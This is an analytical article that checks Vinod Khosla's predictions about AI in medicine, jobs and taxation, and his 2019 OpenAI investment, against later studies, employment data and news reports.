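# Vinod Khosla's record of AI predictions on medicine, jobs and superintelligence

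## Doctors and algorithms

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-American engineer and venture capitalist. He co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its first chief executive, later became a partner at Kleiner Perkins, and now heads his own firm, Khosla Ventures. He has published forecasts about AI in medicine since 2012 and also invests in the field. In *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)* (Xconomy, 2017), he cited Zebra Medical Vision in radiology, AliveCor in cardiology and Ginger.io in mental health as signs of progress. His firm had backed all three. Khosla Ventures now lists OpenAI and the digital therapy company Sword Health among its holdings. He profits if other people share his expectations, but unlike most forecasters, he has also put money behind them.

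Khosla's predictions need to be judged separately on capability, adoption and displacement. Capability is whether AI can do a task at least as well as the people who do it now. Adoption is how much people use AI for that task. Displacement is whether fewer people have jobs doing the work as a result. Several of his medical forecasts have come true on one of these measures and failed on another.

### What he forecast, and for when

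In January 2012 the technology site TechCrunch published Khosla's essay *Do We Need Doctors or Algorithms?* He had torn a knee ligament skiing the month before, he later told Xconomy, and three doctors who saw his MRI scan gave him three different recommendations. He had also looked at health care in India and concluded that no budget could train enough doctors there. To address both problems, he proposed "Dr. A" (Doctor Algorithm), software that would hold a patient's history, test results and genetic data and use them to make a diagnosis.

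Khosla put rough dates on the stages. Software would offer second opinions in three years, or perhaps seven (2015 to 2019). "Bionic software", which amplifies a physician's own understanding, would arrive in five or ten years (2017 to 2022). Within 10 to 15 years (2022 to 2027), he expected to describe his symptoms to a distant descendant of Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, and get an answer "far more accurate" than the average physician of 2012 could give him. That last forecast depended on continued investment and on the American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' association, not quashing the effort politically. He gave no date for his boldest claim, that patients would "eventually" not need the average doctor for 90 to 99% of their medical needs, though the best 10 or 20% of doctors would have to keep improving the software for at least two decades.

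Some later quotations have Khosla promising in 2012 to replace 80% of doctors "within the next decade", but that promise is not in this essay, which uses "the next decade" only about gadgets for checking pulse and blood pressure at home. He made the 80% forecast that August, in a talk at the Health Innovation Summit in San Francisco. The family doctor Davis Liu, who was in the audience, quoted the line in *Vinod Khosla* as "Eighty percent of doctors could be replaced by machines." Imaging Technology News, in *Will Robots Replace Doctors*, reported "at least 80 percent". Liu also recorded some of the reasoning, which was that a machine would need the expertise of a doctor at the 80th percentile to replace that many. On that reading, the number describes a machine better than four in five doctors, though people understandably took it for the share of doctors who would be replaced.

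Khosla soon changed the wording. In a Fortune article, *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, he moved the figure from people to tasks, although he also wrote there that "we'll need fewer doctors". The two versions kept traveling together. In June 2014 MIT Technology Review, in *More Phones, Fewer Doctors*, asked him about 80% of what doctors do, under a subheading that had most doctors out of a job. He was explicit by September 2016, when Khosla, in *"20-Percent Doctor Included" & Dr. Algorithm*, a 110-page paper, wrote: "This is not to say 80-percent of physicians will be replaced". Some accounts date that title to 2012 as well. It is later: the blog post *20 doctors included* (2014) reproduces a tweet of May 20, 2014 linking to a version on his firm's website. (He has since extended the 80% to nearly all jobs.)

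Khosla set a deadline for the task version of his prediction in 2014. In *The Reinvention of Medicine*, subtitled "Dr. Algorithm v0-v7 and Beyond", he wrote that automated systems may displace up to 80% of physicians' medical work in 15 to 20 years, which means between 2029 and 2034. He meant mainly diagnosis, prescribing and monitoring, and left empathy and ethical choices to people. He expected the early versions to be laughable "toddler" systems and compared them with his first cell phone, which was the size of a sewing machine and bolted to the floor of his car. A new generation would follow every two or three years until medicine had its equivalent of the iPhone. He gave each generation a year in the slide deck *2030: 20% doctor included?*, which is undated but has no citations later than 2013. He revised the schedule in March 2019 for a second deck, *20% doctor included*.

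| Version of Dr. Algorithm | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deck | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 |
| March 2019 deck | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 | 2036 |

Khosla's date for the last generation slipped by seven years between decks that are probably five or six years apart, so the predicted wait did not get shorter. On another slide, he first speculated that data science would do more for medicine than all the biological sciences combined "in the next 10 years", and in 2019 he changed that to 15 to 25 years. In the 2016 paper, the 80% was due in a "few decades". A year later he told Xconomy that seven generations would take 20 years, "give or take 10", which means between 2027 and 2047.

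Khosla has always been open about how loose his predictions are. Both decks include the sentence "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right", and in the 2017 interview he said, "I call everything I write speculation, not prediction." This gives readers of the papers fair warning, but the predictions are still hard to score, because a 20-year window is hard to miss and a prediction that gives only a direction, with no date, can't be proven wrong. He has been far less careful on stage and in interviews, especially about radiology.

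### Radiology

Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, which makes their work an obvious first target for software that recognizes patterns. Khosla told CNBC in 2017 that the radiologist's job would "be obsolete in five years", or by 2022, as TechCrunch recalled in *Rad AI, a startup that helps radiologists save time on report generation* (2024). In June 2019, at a conference in Toronto, he said that "radiologists are toast" and that any who still practiced in ten years would be "killing patients every day". TechCrunch's account, which DP Tribune republished as *Why Vinod Khosla thinks radiologists still practicing in 10 years will be 'causing deaths'*, adds that the longer timeline allowed for the time doctors and the public would need to accept that the machines were better. Once his five-year forecast looked likely to fail, Khosla had shifted from predicting when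 the job would be obsolete to predicting when people would adopt the software.

Khosla gave oncologists about 15 years, to 2034. TechCrunch's 2024 piece applied "as long as 15 years" to radiologists, but the 2019 account applies the 15 years to oncology. Khosla had already told Xconomy in 2017 that "There's no reason an oncologist should be a human being", but in the same answer he praised the community oncologists of Fresno and Stockton who know their patients' families and could work with an AI adviser. He wanted to automate the specialist's knowledge, so in Toronto he expected general practitioners to become more valuable. That fits poorly with the 2012 essay, which described the routine visit as the part a computer could most easily take over.

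The year 2022 has passed, and radiologists are in short supply. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer says in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay rose 9% in a year to reach $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Residency programs offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 article in Works in Progress. The technologists who operate the scanners, a separate and lower-paid job, are also in short supply. The San Francisco Bay Area is 600 short, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

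Demand for radiologists held up for several reasons, only some of which concern the quality of the software. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and nobody has settled who is responsible for a diagnosis that an AI misses. Herpfer argues that radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes perform procedures, so time saved on images goes into other tasks. Mousa cites a study at three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Detection and triage algorithms can even slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true alarms from the false ones, Stanford's Curtis Langlotz said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

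The volume of scanning also matters, and experts disagree about it. The Harvard economist David Cutler and co-authors argued in JAMA Health Forum in 2026 that falling use of imaging had let the US get by without more radiologists. The Neiman Institute, a research body set up by the American College of Radiology, replied in October. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* that Cutler's data stop in 2016. Since then, Medicare patients have had substantially more CT and MRI scans, radiologists' workloads have hit record highs, and waits for readings have lengthened. The institute has an interest in the answer, but its data are newer. Neither side finds that software has reduced the number of radiologists.

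The 2017 forecast therefore failed on both displacement and adoption. The 2019 forecast has three years to run, and its medical half is less absurd than it sounds. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI sorted the images by risk and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the reading workload by 44%. A radiologist who refuses such help in 2029 may well be giving patients worse care. But a radiologist still looked at every image in the trial, so the results support radiologists using AI and provide little evidence about replacing them. Khosla's firm also backed this approach in 2024 by investing in Rad AI, which sells report-writing software to radiologists.

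### What AI can diagnose, and who uses it

The evidence for Khosla's view is much stronger outside radiology. In 2025 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step test. The AI or the doctor started with a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, each with a price, before giving a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model got 80% right, or 85.5% when the researchers let it spend more. Twenty-one practicing generalist physicians averaged 20% and spent more than the 80% version. The gap overstates the AI's advantage because the doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, as they would with a baffling patient. The cases were also puzzles chosen for publication and included no healthy people, so the test could not show whether the AI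 would over-diagnose them.

Google's AMIE, a chatbot for medical interviews, was tested in something closer to an ordinary consultation. In a 2025 Nature study by Tao Tu and colleagues, actors played patients in 159 scenarios and chatted by text with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. However, most doctors don't usually work by text chat with patients they have never met, and the study did not include physical examinations.

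The study with real patients had a more modest result. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tried an OpenAI-based assistant that checked clinicians' decisions in the background and warned them of likely errors. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients in the two groups reported no significant difference in how they felt afterward. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, and Khosla's firm holds a stake in OpenAI.

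By these results, Khosla was late on the near deadlines he set in 2012 and roughly on time with the distant one. A general-purpose second opinion worth having did not exist by 2019 but came with the chatbots of late 2022 and 2023. The Penda assistant is almost exactly his "bionic software", but it arrived in 2025 rather than by 2022. The phone assistant that beats the average physician, due by 2027, already exists for problems that a patient can describe in writing, and all three studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. For problems that need an examination, the claim remains unproven.

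The progress Khosla predicted also came from a technology he had not expected, language models trained mostly on text, with no stream of data from the patient's body. In 2012 he had expected it to come through wristbands, genomes and IBM's Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy, though by 2017 he was dismissing Watson as "statistics". He had come somewhat closer by March 2019, when he tentatively placed software that answers clinical questions on the fly in v2, the generation of 2023, and that date was right to within months.

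The companies Khosla gave as early examples had mixed results. In 2012 he disclosed that he had invested in Jawbone, and he expected its wristband, or something like it, to track heart rate, stress and perhaps traces of cancer in the breath within a few years. Jawbone went into liquidation in 2017. AliveCor did what he said it would, and still sells pocket electrocardiogram recorders that detect irregular heart rhythms. Khosla said Ginger.io would read a person's mental state from phone activity better than a psychiatrist. The company turned to offering human coaches and therapists by text and video, and merged with the meditation company Headspace in 2021.

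In an AMA survey, 66% of US physicians used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier. They used it mostly for notes, billing codes and other paperwork, and only about one in eight used it to help with diagnosis. These figures are two years old and probably too low now. Patients have taken up AI faster than their doctors because they don't need anyone's permission. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. *Will AI Replace Doctors?* (Battelle, 2025) reports Khosla's 2024 forecast that AI would soon make medical care essentially free and let doctors stretch their knowledge and caregiving five- to tenfold. The forecast that care would be free has partly come true, since medical advice now costs almost nothing, but patients and insurers still have to pay for scans, drugs and surgery.

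Prescribing without a doctor has barely begun. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic run a pilot in which AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs on its own. The pilot covers chronic conditions and excludes opioids and other controlled drugs. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Khosla included "monitoring and prescription" in his 80%, and renewals are the easiest part of that work. To reach 80% by 2034, regulators and insurers would have to go much further, and quickly. That seems possible given the evidence on AI's capability, but unlikely given how medicine has adopted new technology.

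### What the doctors objected

In 2012, Liu objected partly to Khosla's evidence, asking "where did he get that 80 percent statistic?" It is still a good question, because Khosla repeated the number in the 2014 article and in both decks without deriving it. Liu also disputed the advice to build companies outside the medical system. He argued that entrepreneurs had to work with doctors, and noted that the summit's other speakers had all praised what different groups contribute, most vocally the doctors who had become entrepreneurs and the people who had worked with doctors. The record on this point is mixed. Technology companies built the models, as Khosla expected, but Penda, the clinic chain where the tool helped, had fitted it to its own routines and coached its staff to use it.

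In a reply written after May 2014, The New Atlantis accepted Khosla's claims about the technology for the sake of argument and disputed the rest of his case. It argued that the 15-minute visit ending in a prescription is the exception. Much of medicine consists of getting a diabetic patient to take her pills, or talking a worried parent out of antibiotics that will not help, and this takes persuasion and trust built over time. The Penda result offers weak support for that view. Better decisions by the clinician did not measurably change how patients felt, but many of the complaints people bring to a primary care clinic clear up by themselves.

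The reply's claim that a computer "cannot earn a patient's confidence", because people want a human being to hear their secrets, also looks wrong now. Millions of people confide their symptoms to chatbots every day, and the actors who tested AMIE preferred its manner to the doctors'. One of Liu's readers was also wrong to think that computers would need decades to match human judgment, at least in cases where the facts are already written down.

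Isaac Kohane, who edits the journal NEJM AI, expects AI to transform medicine radically, but he says in *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026) that it lacks real-world common sense and misses what posture and body language reveal. Since 2012, Khosla has answered such objections by saying that people should provide the human part of care, but that they should be chosen for kindness and don't necessarily need a medical degree. He and his critics largely agree that someone should stay in the room with the patient. They disagree about whether that person has to be a doctor, which none of the trials so far has tested.

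## Eighty percent of the work in eighty percent of jobs

By October 2023 Khosla had extended his 80% figure from doctors to nearly the whole economy. He predicted that AI would be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, including those of farm workers, assembly line workers and salespeople as well as oncologists, structural engineers and chip designers. He offers the figure as an estimate and gives no calculation for it.

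### What the two numbers mean

In an economy of 100 equally large jobs, if AI can do 80% of the work in 80 of them, it can do 0.8 × 80 = 64% of all the work, plus whatever it can do in the other 20, about which Khosla makes no claim. He seems to have done this calculation himself. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, quotes him in March 2026 as saying "80% of all jobs, so two-thirds of all jobs". The "two-thirds" only makes sense if it refers to the 64%, which is a share of work, not of jobs.

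If AI does 80% of the work in a full-time job, one day's work a week is left. An employer with five such workers could keep one to do what remains, keep all five on reduced hours, or keep all five and produce far more. Khosla's forecast is compatible with any of these outcomes, whereas "80% of jobs replaced" describes only mass layoffs.

Journalists almost immediately turned Khosla's claim about the work AI could do into a prediction about the jobs it would replace. Roberts (2023), in *Billionaire AI investor Vinod Khosla's advice to college students*, wrote that he predicted "80% of 80% of all jobs" would be "made obsolete". In July 2025, Fortune published Lutz (2025), *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs*, but the article quoted Khosla as saying only that AI "will be able to do" the work. Fortune disclosed that it had used generative AI for the first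 draft. New India Abroad's *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs* printed the same Khosla sentence twice, once with both 80% figures and once with only one.

Khosla shares the blame, since he told Entrepreneur in May 2026 that AI would "be able to do 80% of all jobs by 2030" (Shibu, 2026, *This Billionaire Investor in OpenAI and Instacart Says AI Will Be Able*), not 80% of the work in 80% of jobs. A month later, in the Financial Times essay *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), he was "certain" that AI "will do" the work. He had been more careful in September 2024, when he warned in Khosla Ventures' *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* that some societies may not allow AI to do every job it can do. His claims about jobs in general have drifted from replacing tasks to replacing people, the reverse of his shift on doctors.

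### The moving deadline

| Date | Source | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Roberts | in the coming decade | 2033 |
| September 2024 | Khosla Ventures | "possibly", over the next 25 years | 2049 |
| July 2025 | Lutz | "within the next five years" | 2030 |
| August 2025 | New India Abroad | "within the next three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2026 | Lichtenberg | "starting in about 2030" | 2030 or later |
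| May 2026 | Shibu | "by 2030" | 2030 |

Khosla moved his deadline 16 years later and then 19 years earlier, within two years. New evidence could justify the move to an earlier date, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and AI agents began during 2025 to finish programming tasks that took people hours. But AI had not become less capable in the year before the essay, so new evidence can't explain the initial delay.

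Loose wording explains more of the variation in Khosla's dates. His 2024 essay gives the 25-year figure twice, but it also says AI will take over job functions autonomously "likely in the next decade". That same month, Royle (2024), in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*, quoted the estimate as "80% of 80% of all jobs, maybe more", with no date. Khosla also published a summary about a quarter as long as the essay, so the two wordings may come from different versions, or he may have edited the text. In March 2026, City AM's *OpenAI investor calls for tax overhaul as AI reshapes jobs market* still gave the 25-year version. Khosla doesn't mention the earlier dates in his Financial Times essay or explain why he changed them.

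He also wrote in 2024 that life "may not feel dramatically different" for five years, and that dramatic change would come in 10 to 20 years, between 2034 and 2044. This is consistent with the 2030 deadline if AI becomes able to do the work around 2030 and employers take several more years to use it. But he now expects the decade from 2030 to 2040 to be "really chaotic", and wants a new tax system in place by 2030. Both predictions together would require life to go from familiar in 2029 to chaotic soon after 2030. The slower change he predicted in 2024 seems more believable, given how slowly hospitals and clinics have adopted tools that work.

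### From AI interns to a three-day week

The economic argument in Khosla's 2024 essay starts modestly, with one knowledge worker overseeing four or five AI "interns" and doubling her output. Over the following decade, output per worker would rise two to five times, with people still checking most critical work. Khosla added in 2026 that the interns would be learning the job in order to take it over (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get*).

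Even the intern stage could eliminate many jobs. If demand stays the same, a firm whose workers become twice as productive needs half as many of them, and a firm whose workers become five times as productive needs a fifth as many. The number of jobs lost therefore depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. Khosla's example is doctors' pay. A million American doctors earning $300,000 to $400,000 each cost $300 to $400 billion a year. If AI cut the cost of medical expertise by 90%, patients would have to use ten times as much of it to keep spending at about $350 billion.

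Khosla says it is hard to know whether people would use more of a service if it became cheaper. People don't break more legs because orthopedic care is cheap, but they might use far more preventive, chronic and mental health care, which many now go without. Economists call the strong form of this the Jevons paradox, in which people sometimes use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that the total rises. He expects no such increase in accounting, because regulation determines how many audits a company needs.

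The example is good, and more candid than most of what he says on stage, but it overlooks that level spending would not mean level employment. If AI supplies the extra care, the $350 billion goes to whoever owns the AI, and doctors lose their income even though demand grew tenfold. Doctors' pay is also only about 7% of the roughly $5 trillion Americans spend on health care each year, so removing all of it would leave care far from "near free".

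Khosla expects supply to outrun demand in most sectors and prices to fall. Pay would fall for both skilled and unskilled workers, and owners of capital would gain. He therefore expects both abundance and widening inequality, and thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, "may be the best equalizer". He imagines a three-day week in 10 to 20 years. His own figures imply a shorter one, since 36% of a five-day week is less than two days, but people would presumably want to consume more than they do now.

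Khosla has changed his predictions about falling prices as well as his deadlines. Entrepreneur India's *Vinod Khosla's AI Vision* reports him saying in 2025 that $10,000 in 2050 would buy what $50,000 buys today, which requires prices to fall by about 6% a year. By March 2026 he was predicting that $10,000 in 2040 would buy more than $100,000 does now, which requires a fall of about 15% a year for 14 years. By comparison, US consumer prices fell by only about a quarter in total between 1929 and 1933. His prediction also covers housing, although robots can't create more land in San Francisco.

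### What AI can do by the end of 2026

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is probably the closest test of the forecast's first half. It uses 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took human professionals about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported pass rates of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

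That is a large rise in 13 months, though 41.3% is only about half of Khosla's 80%. The index counts finished projects, so an agent that does nine tenths of a project well and spoils the rest gets no credit. Khosla's figure is a share of the work within a job, and AI would score higher on that measure. On the other hand, the projects come with a clear brief and leave out meetings, colleagues and clients who change their minds.

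Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test closer to ordinary employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its staff. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. These scores measure the quality of the output, while Khosla's 80% is the share of a job's work that AI can do, and an employer can't necessarily use a report that is 82% good. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

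Both tests cover only work done at a computer. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. To reach 80 jobs in 100, AI would have to do most of the work in at least 43 that people can't do from home, and many of those need robots. In the 2024 essay Khosla put robots "maybe 5-10 years behind AI software". If software gets there in 2030, robots follow between 2035 and 2040, and the 2030 deadline for 80% of all jobs fails on his own assumptions. (He has sped up the robots too. In 2024 he imagined a billion two-legged robots in 25 years, and by 2026 in ten.)

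2030 looks quite possible for computer work alone at the current pace, but unlikely for 80% of all jobs. Khosla's original date of 2033 looks only somewhat more likely for those.

### Who uses it, and who has lost work

Adoption is well behind capability. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, fewer than one in five firms were using AI at the turn of 2026, although many firms in the survey are tiny. Rogelberg cites a survey of thousands of senior executives, 90% of whom had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% through 2029, while Khosla expects AI interns to at least double it within about a decade.

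The payments company Block cut 4,000 people, 40% of its staff, in early 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the layoffs to "intelligence tools". Fortune (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month. That is about 0.3% of the more than five million Americans who leave their jobs each month, based on *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* (Muresiano, 2026), which counts roughly 63 million who quit, retired or lost their jobs in 2025, and as many hires.

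Young people in exposed jobs have fared worse than the totals suggest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), used records from the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations after late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Labor market impacts of AI*, by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic (2026), found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into those jobs. If AI is displacing workers, it seems to be doing so mainly through reduced hiring, which layoff figures miss.

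Most of this evidence predates the models of autumn 2026, so it may understate what is happening now. Still, the effects it shows are far smaller than the loss Khosla described to Fortune, when he said that "$15 trillion" of US labor income "will mostly go away". His most definite forecast of displacement, that nobody will need to work by 2040, has not yet come due.

Economists mostly doubt that he will be right even then. Muresiano, writing for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low and simple taxes, points out that workers' share of national income has stayed roughly stable through a century of labor-saving machines. People might take the gains as leisure. Citadel Securities observed in early 2026 that demand for software engineers, whose jobs were supposedly among the first that AI would replace, was up 11% from a year earlier. Deutsche Bank's in-house AI tool forecast 92 million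 jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030, but the World Economic Forum had published the same numbers in January 2025, so the forecast adds little independent evidence.

Khosla has argued for over a decade against economists who dismiss fears of lasting job loss as a "Luddite fallacy". In an essay for Khosla Ventures, he complained that even the more thoughtful ones, including Brynjolfsson, missed how machine learning differs from past technology. In 2017 he told Xconomy that every economist at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting had proposed more education as the remedy. Retraining worked before, he argues, because people could move to work that machines did badly, but they will have no such work to move to once machines have better judgment than people. He adds that farming took 70 years to shrink from over 40% of the US workforce to 4%, and that AI will displace workers much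 faster.

The reply is a strong argument against retraining, but it doesn't show that jobs will disappear. Even if machines are better at everything, people can keep working as long as there are too few machines to do it all, because the machines are more valuable when reserved for what they do best. But competition from machines would hold down wages. Khosla expects a household robot to cost a few hundred dollars a month, and a person doing the same work could hardly charge much more. He concedes that people also pay extra for things made by hand, and he now expects 50 million Americans to be back at work as "micro-entrepreneurs" by 2035. That is more than a quarter of today's labor force, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction that the need to work will end five years later.

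### Taxes, basic income and politics

Khosla argues for redistribution partly out of self-preservation. "Capitalism is by permission of democracy," he says, and voters who lose their livelihoods will withdraw that permission. TechSpot reports that in February 2026 he proposed on X to tax capital gains, the profits from selling assets, like ordinary income and to exempt 125 million people from income tax. By March, his proposed exemption covered everyone earning under $100,000. Senator Maria Cantwell, who shared a panel with him that month, demurred, saying in Fortune (2026) that Congress is "a little better at the near term".

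He published the argument at length in two essays. Khosla, in *Refounding America*, subtitled "The Tax Code Needs to Change in the Age of AI", made the case to readers of The Information, a technology news site. It opens with almost the same line as the Financial Times essay, about renegotiating "society's basic economic contract". In the latter he gives numbers:

- After 2028, taxing capital gains as income would raise about $400 billion a year. The money would go first to people whose work AI has affected, and then to refunding the income tax of 75 million people who earn under $75,000.
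- After 2030, a 20% tax on AI computing and on revenue from robots that replace workers would raise $150 to $200 billion a year within five years.
- Medical advice, tutoring and legal aid would become nearly free, and a national fund would own shares in AI companies. At a conference in 2025, according to The American Bazaar, he had floated taking 10% of every public company for such a fund.

The sums are small next to the problem he describes. The income tax refund costs $75 billion for 75 million people, or $1,000 each, and gives nothing to people with no income. The $400 billion is under 3% of the $15 trillion in pay he expects mostly to vanish, and it is probably optimistic, since investors can delay selling when the rate goes up. The trillion dollars a year he hopes for by the late 2030s would give each of some 270 million American adults about $3,700, well short of the $10,000 he thinks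 will buy a comfortable life by 2040. The plan would cushion moderate job losses, but it would need to be several times larger for the losses he predicts.

Muresiano opposes any tax on AI, arguing that it would penalize a useful technology and that existing taxes on profits, property and capital gains will capture the new wealth anyway. This is a reasonable argument for waiting on an AI tax, which Khosla himself dislikes, but a weak one against taxing capital gains more heavily. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in Congress to tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, and spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure and care work.

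In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036. Khosla replied on X that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In 2024 Khosla had put the same abundance "perhaps 25 years ahead", so he had again moved the date up by more than a decade. The condition is sensible and resembles his 2012 proviso about the American Medical Association, but it also lets him blame politicians if people still need their wages in 2036.

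## The 2019 investment in OpenAI and the 2023 board crisis

In 2019 Khosla Ventures put $50 million into OpenAI, a research lab of about 100 people that was not trying to build commercial products. The investment was twice as large as any initial investment Khosla had made in 40 years. People often cite it as proof that he foresaw the current pace of AI progress.

### How he came to invest

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, and Elon Musk was its most prominent backer. Its costs soon outgrew its donations. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that the research director, Ilya Sutskever, had earned more than $1.9 million in 2016, and computing cost millions more. Musk left the board in February 2018 and cut his funding. OpenAI attributed his departure to a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI.

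In a March 2026 interview quoted in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla said that Musk had committed a billion dollars to OpenAI and then "reneged because he wanted to be in control", so its chief executive, Sam Altman, had to find money elsewhere. Khosla admitted that he "wasn't privy" to the internal battles. He also had an interest in the story, since Musk was suing to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Evidence from that lawsuit makes Altman's side look worse than Khosla's account does. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in his private notes in 2017 that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. Musk may well have wanted control, but his partners were also looking for a way to escape his control before he left.

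Khosla's firm bought 5% of OpenAI at a $1 billion valuation. *OpenAI’s original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that he sent his fund's investors an apology letter, the only one in the firm's history, conceding how "foolhardy" the deal looked. He says he invested partly for geopolitical reasons. Google was well ahead, the Chinese company Baidu was recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters, and he wanted "another AI effort in the West". He gave that explanation in 2026 and a similar one in 2023, both after ChatGPT had made the investment look wise.

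### The cap and the board

To raise money, the nonprofit set up a company, OpenAI LP, and kept control of it. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond that. OpenAI (2019) announced the structure on March 11, capping returns for the first round at 100 times the investment and naming Khosla Ventures among the investors. Accounts of the multiple vary because it fell for later investors. Khosla's $50 million could therefore return at most $5 billion under the first-round cap. Critics thought this was hardly a limit, since, as TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after making $1 billion.

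The nonprofit's board limited investors more than the profit cap did. Every investor signed an agreement that OpenAI's charter came first, even if that cost them their whole stake, and a big purple box at the start of the paperwork emphasized this. Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

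### What the bet implies about his timelines

Suppose success pays the full 100 times the $50 million stake and failure loses everything. If the probability of success is *p*, the expected payout is *p* × $5 billion, so the investment breaks even at a *p* of 1%, ignoring the wait. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to wait ten years needs an average payout of about $310 million, which raises the break-even probability to about 6%.

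Khosla was used to much better odds than that. In a 2019 conversation in Cleveland, published by Khosla Ventures, he said he was "very comfortable" being wrong 80% of the time. If he had the remaining 20% chance of being right about OpenAI, the bet had an expected payout of $1 billion.

Success also didn't require superintelligence, or even AI that matches people at most tasks. A 5% stake reaches $5 billion when the company is worth $100 billion, or $200 billion if later funding rounds halve the stake. Adobe was already worth more than $100 billion in 2019, mostly from selling design software. Someone who thought human-level AI was 40 years away could sensibly have made the same investment if he expected useful products sooner. Venture funds usually have to return their investors' money within ten years or a little longer, so Khosla presumably expected OpenAI to have something valuable to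 sell by about 2030. We can't infer much more about his timelines from the investment.

He seems to have expected slower progress at the time than he does now. In *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 essay for Khosla Ventures, he warned of dangers that would arrive "long before" AI took over jobs. In March 2019, the same month OpenAI announced his investment, he pushed back his schedule for Dr. Algorithm. In Cleveland he gave no date for general AI and said that people's resistance to change would limit progress in medicine more than anything else. He was better at predicting what AI would do than when. He says his firm's 2017 fundraising deck already used the term "synthetic media" for what image generators now produce.

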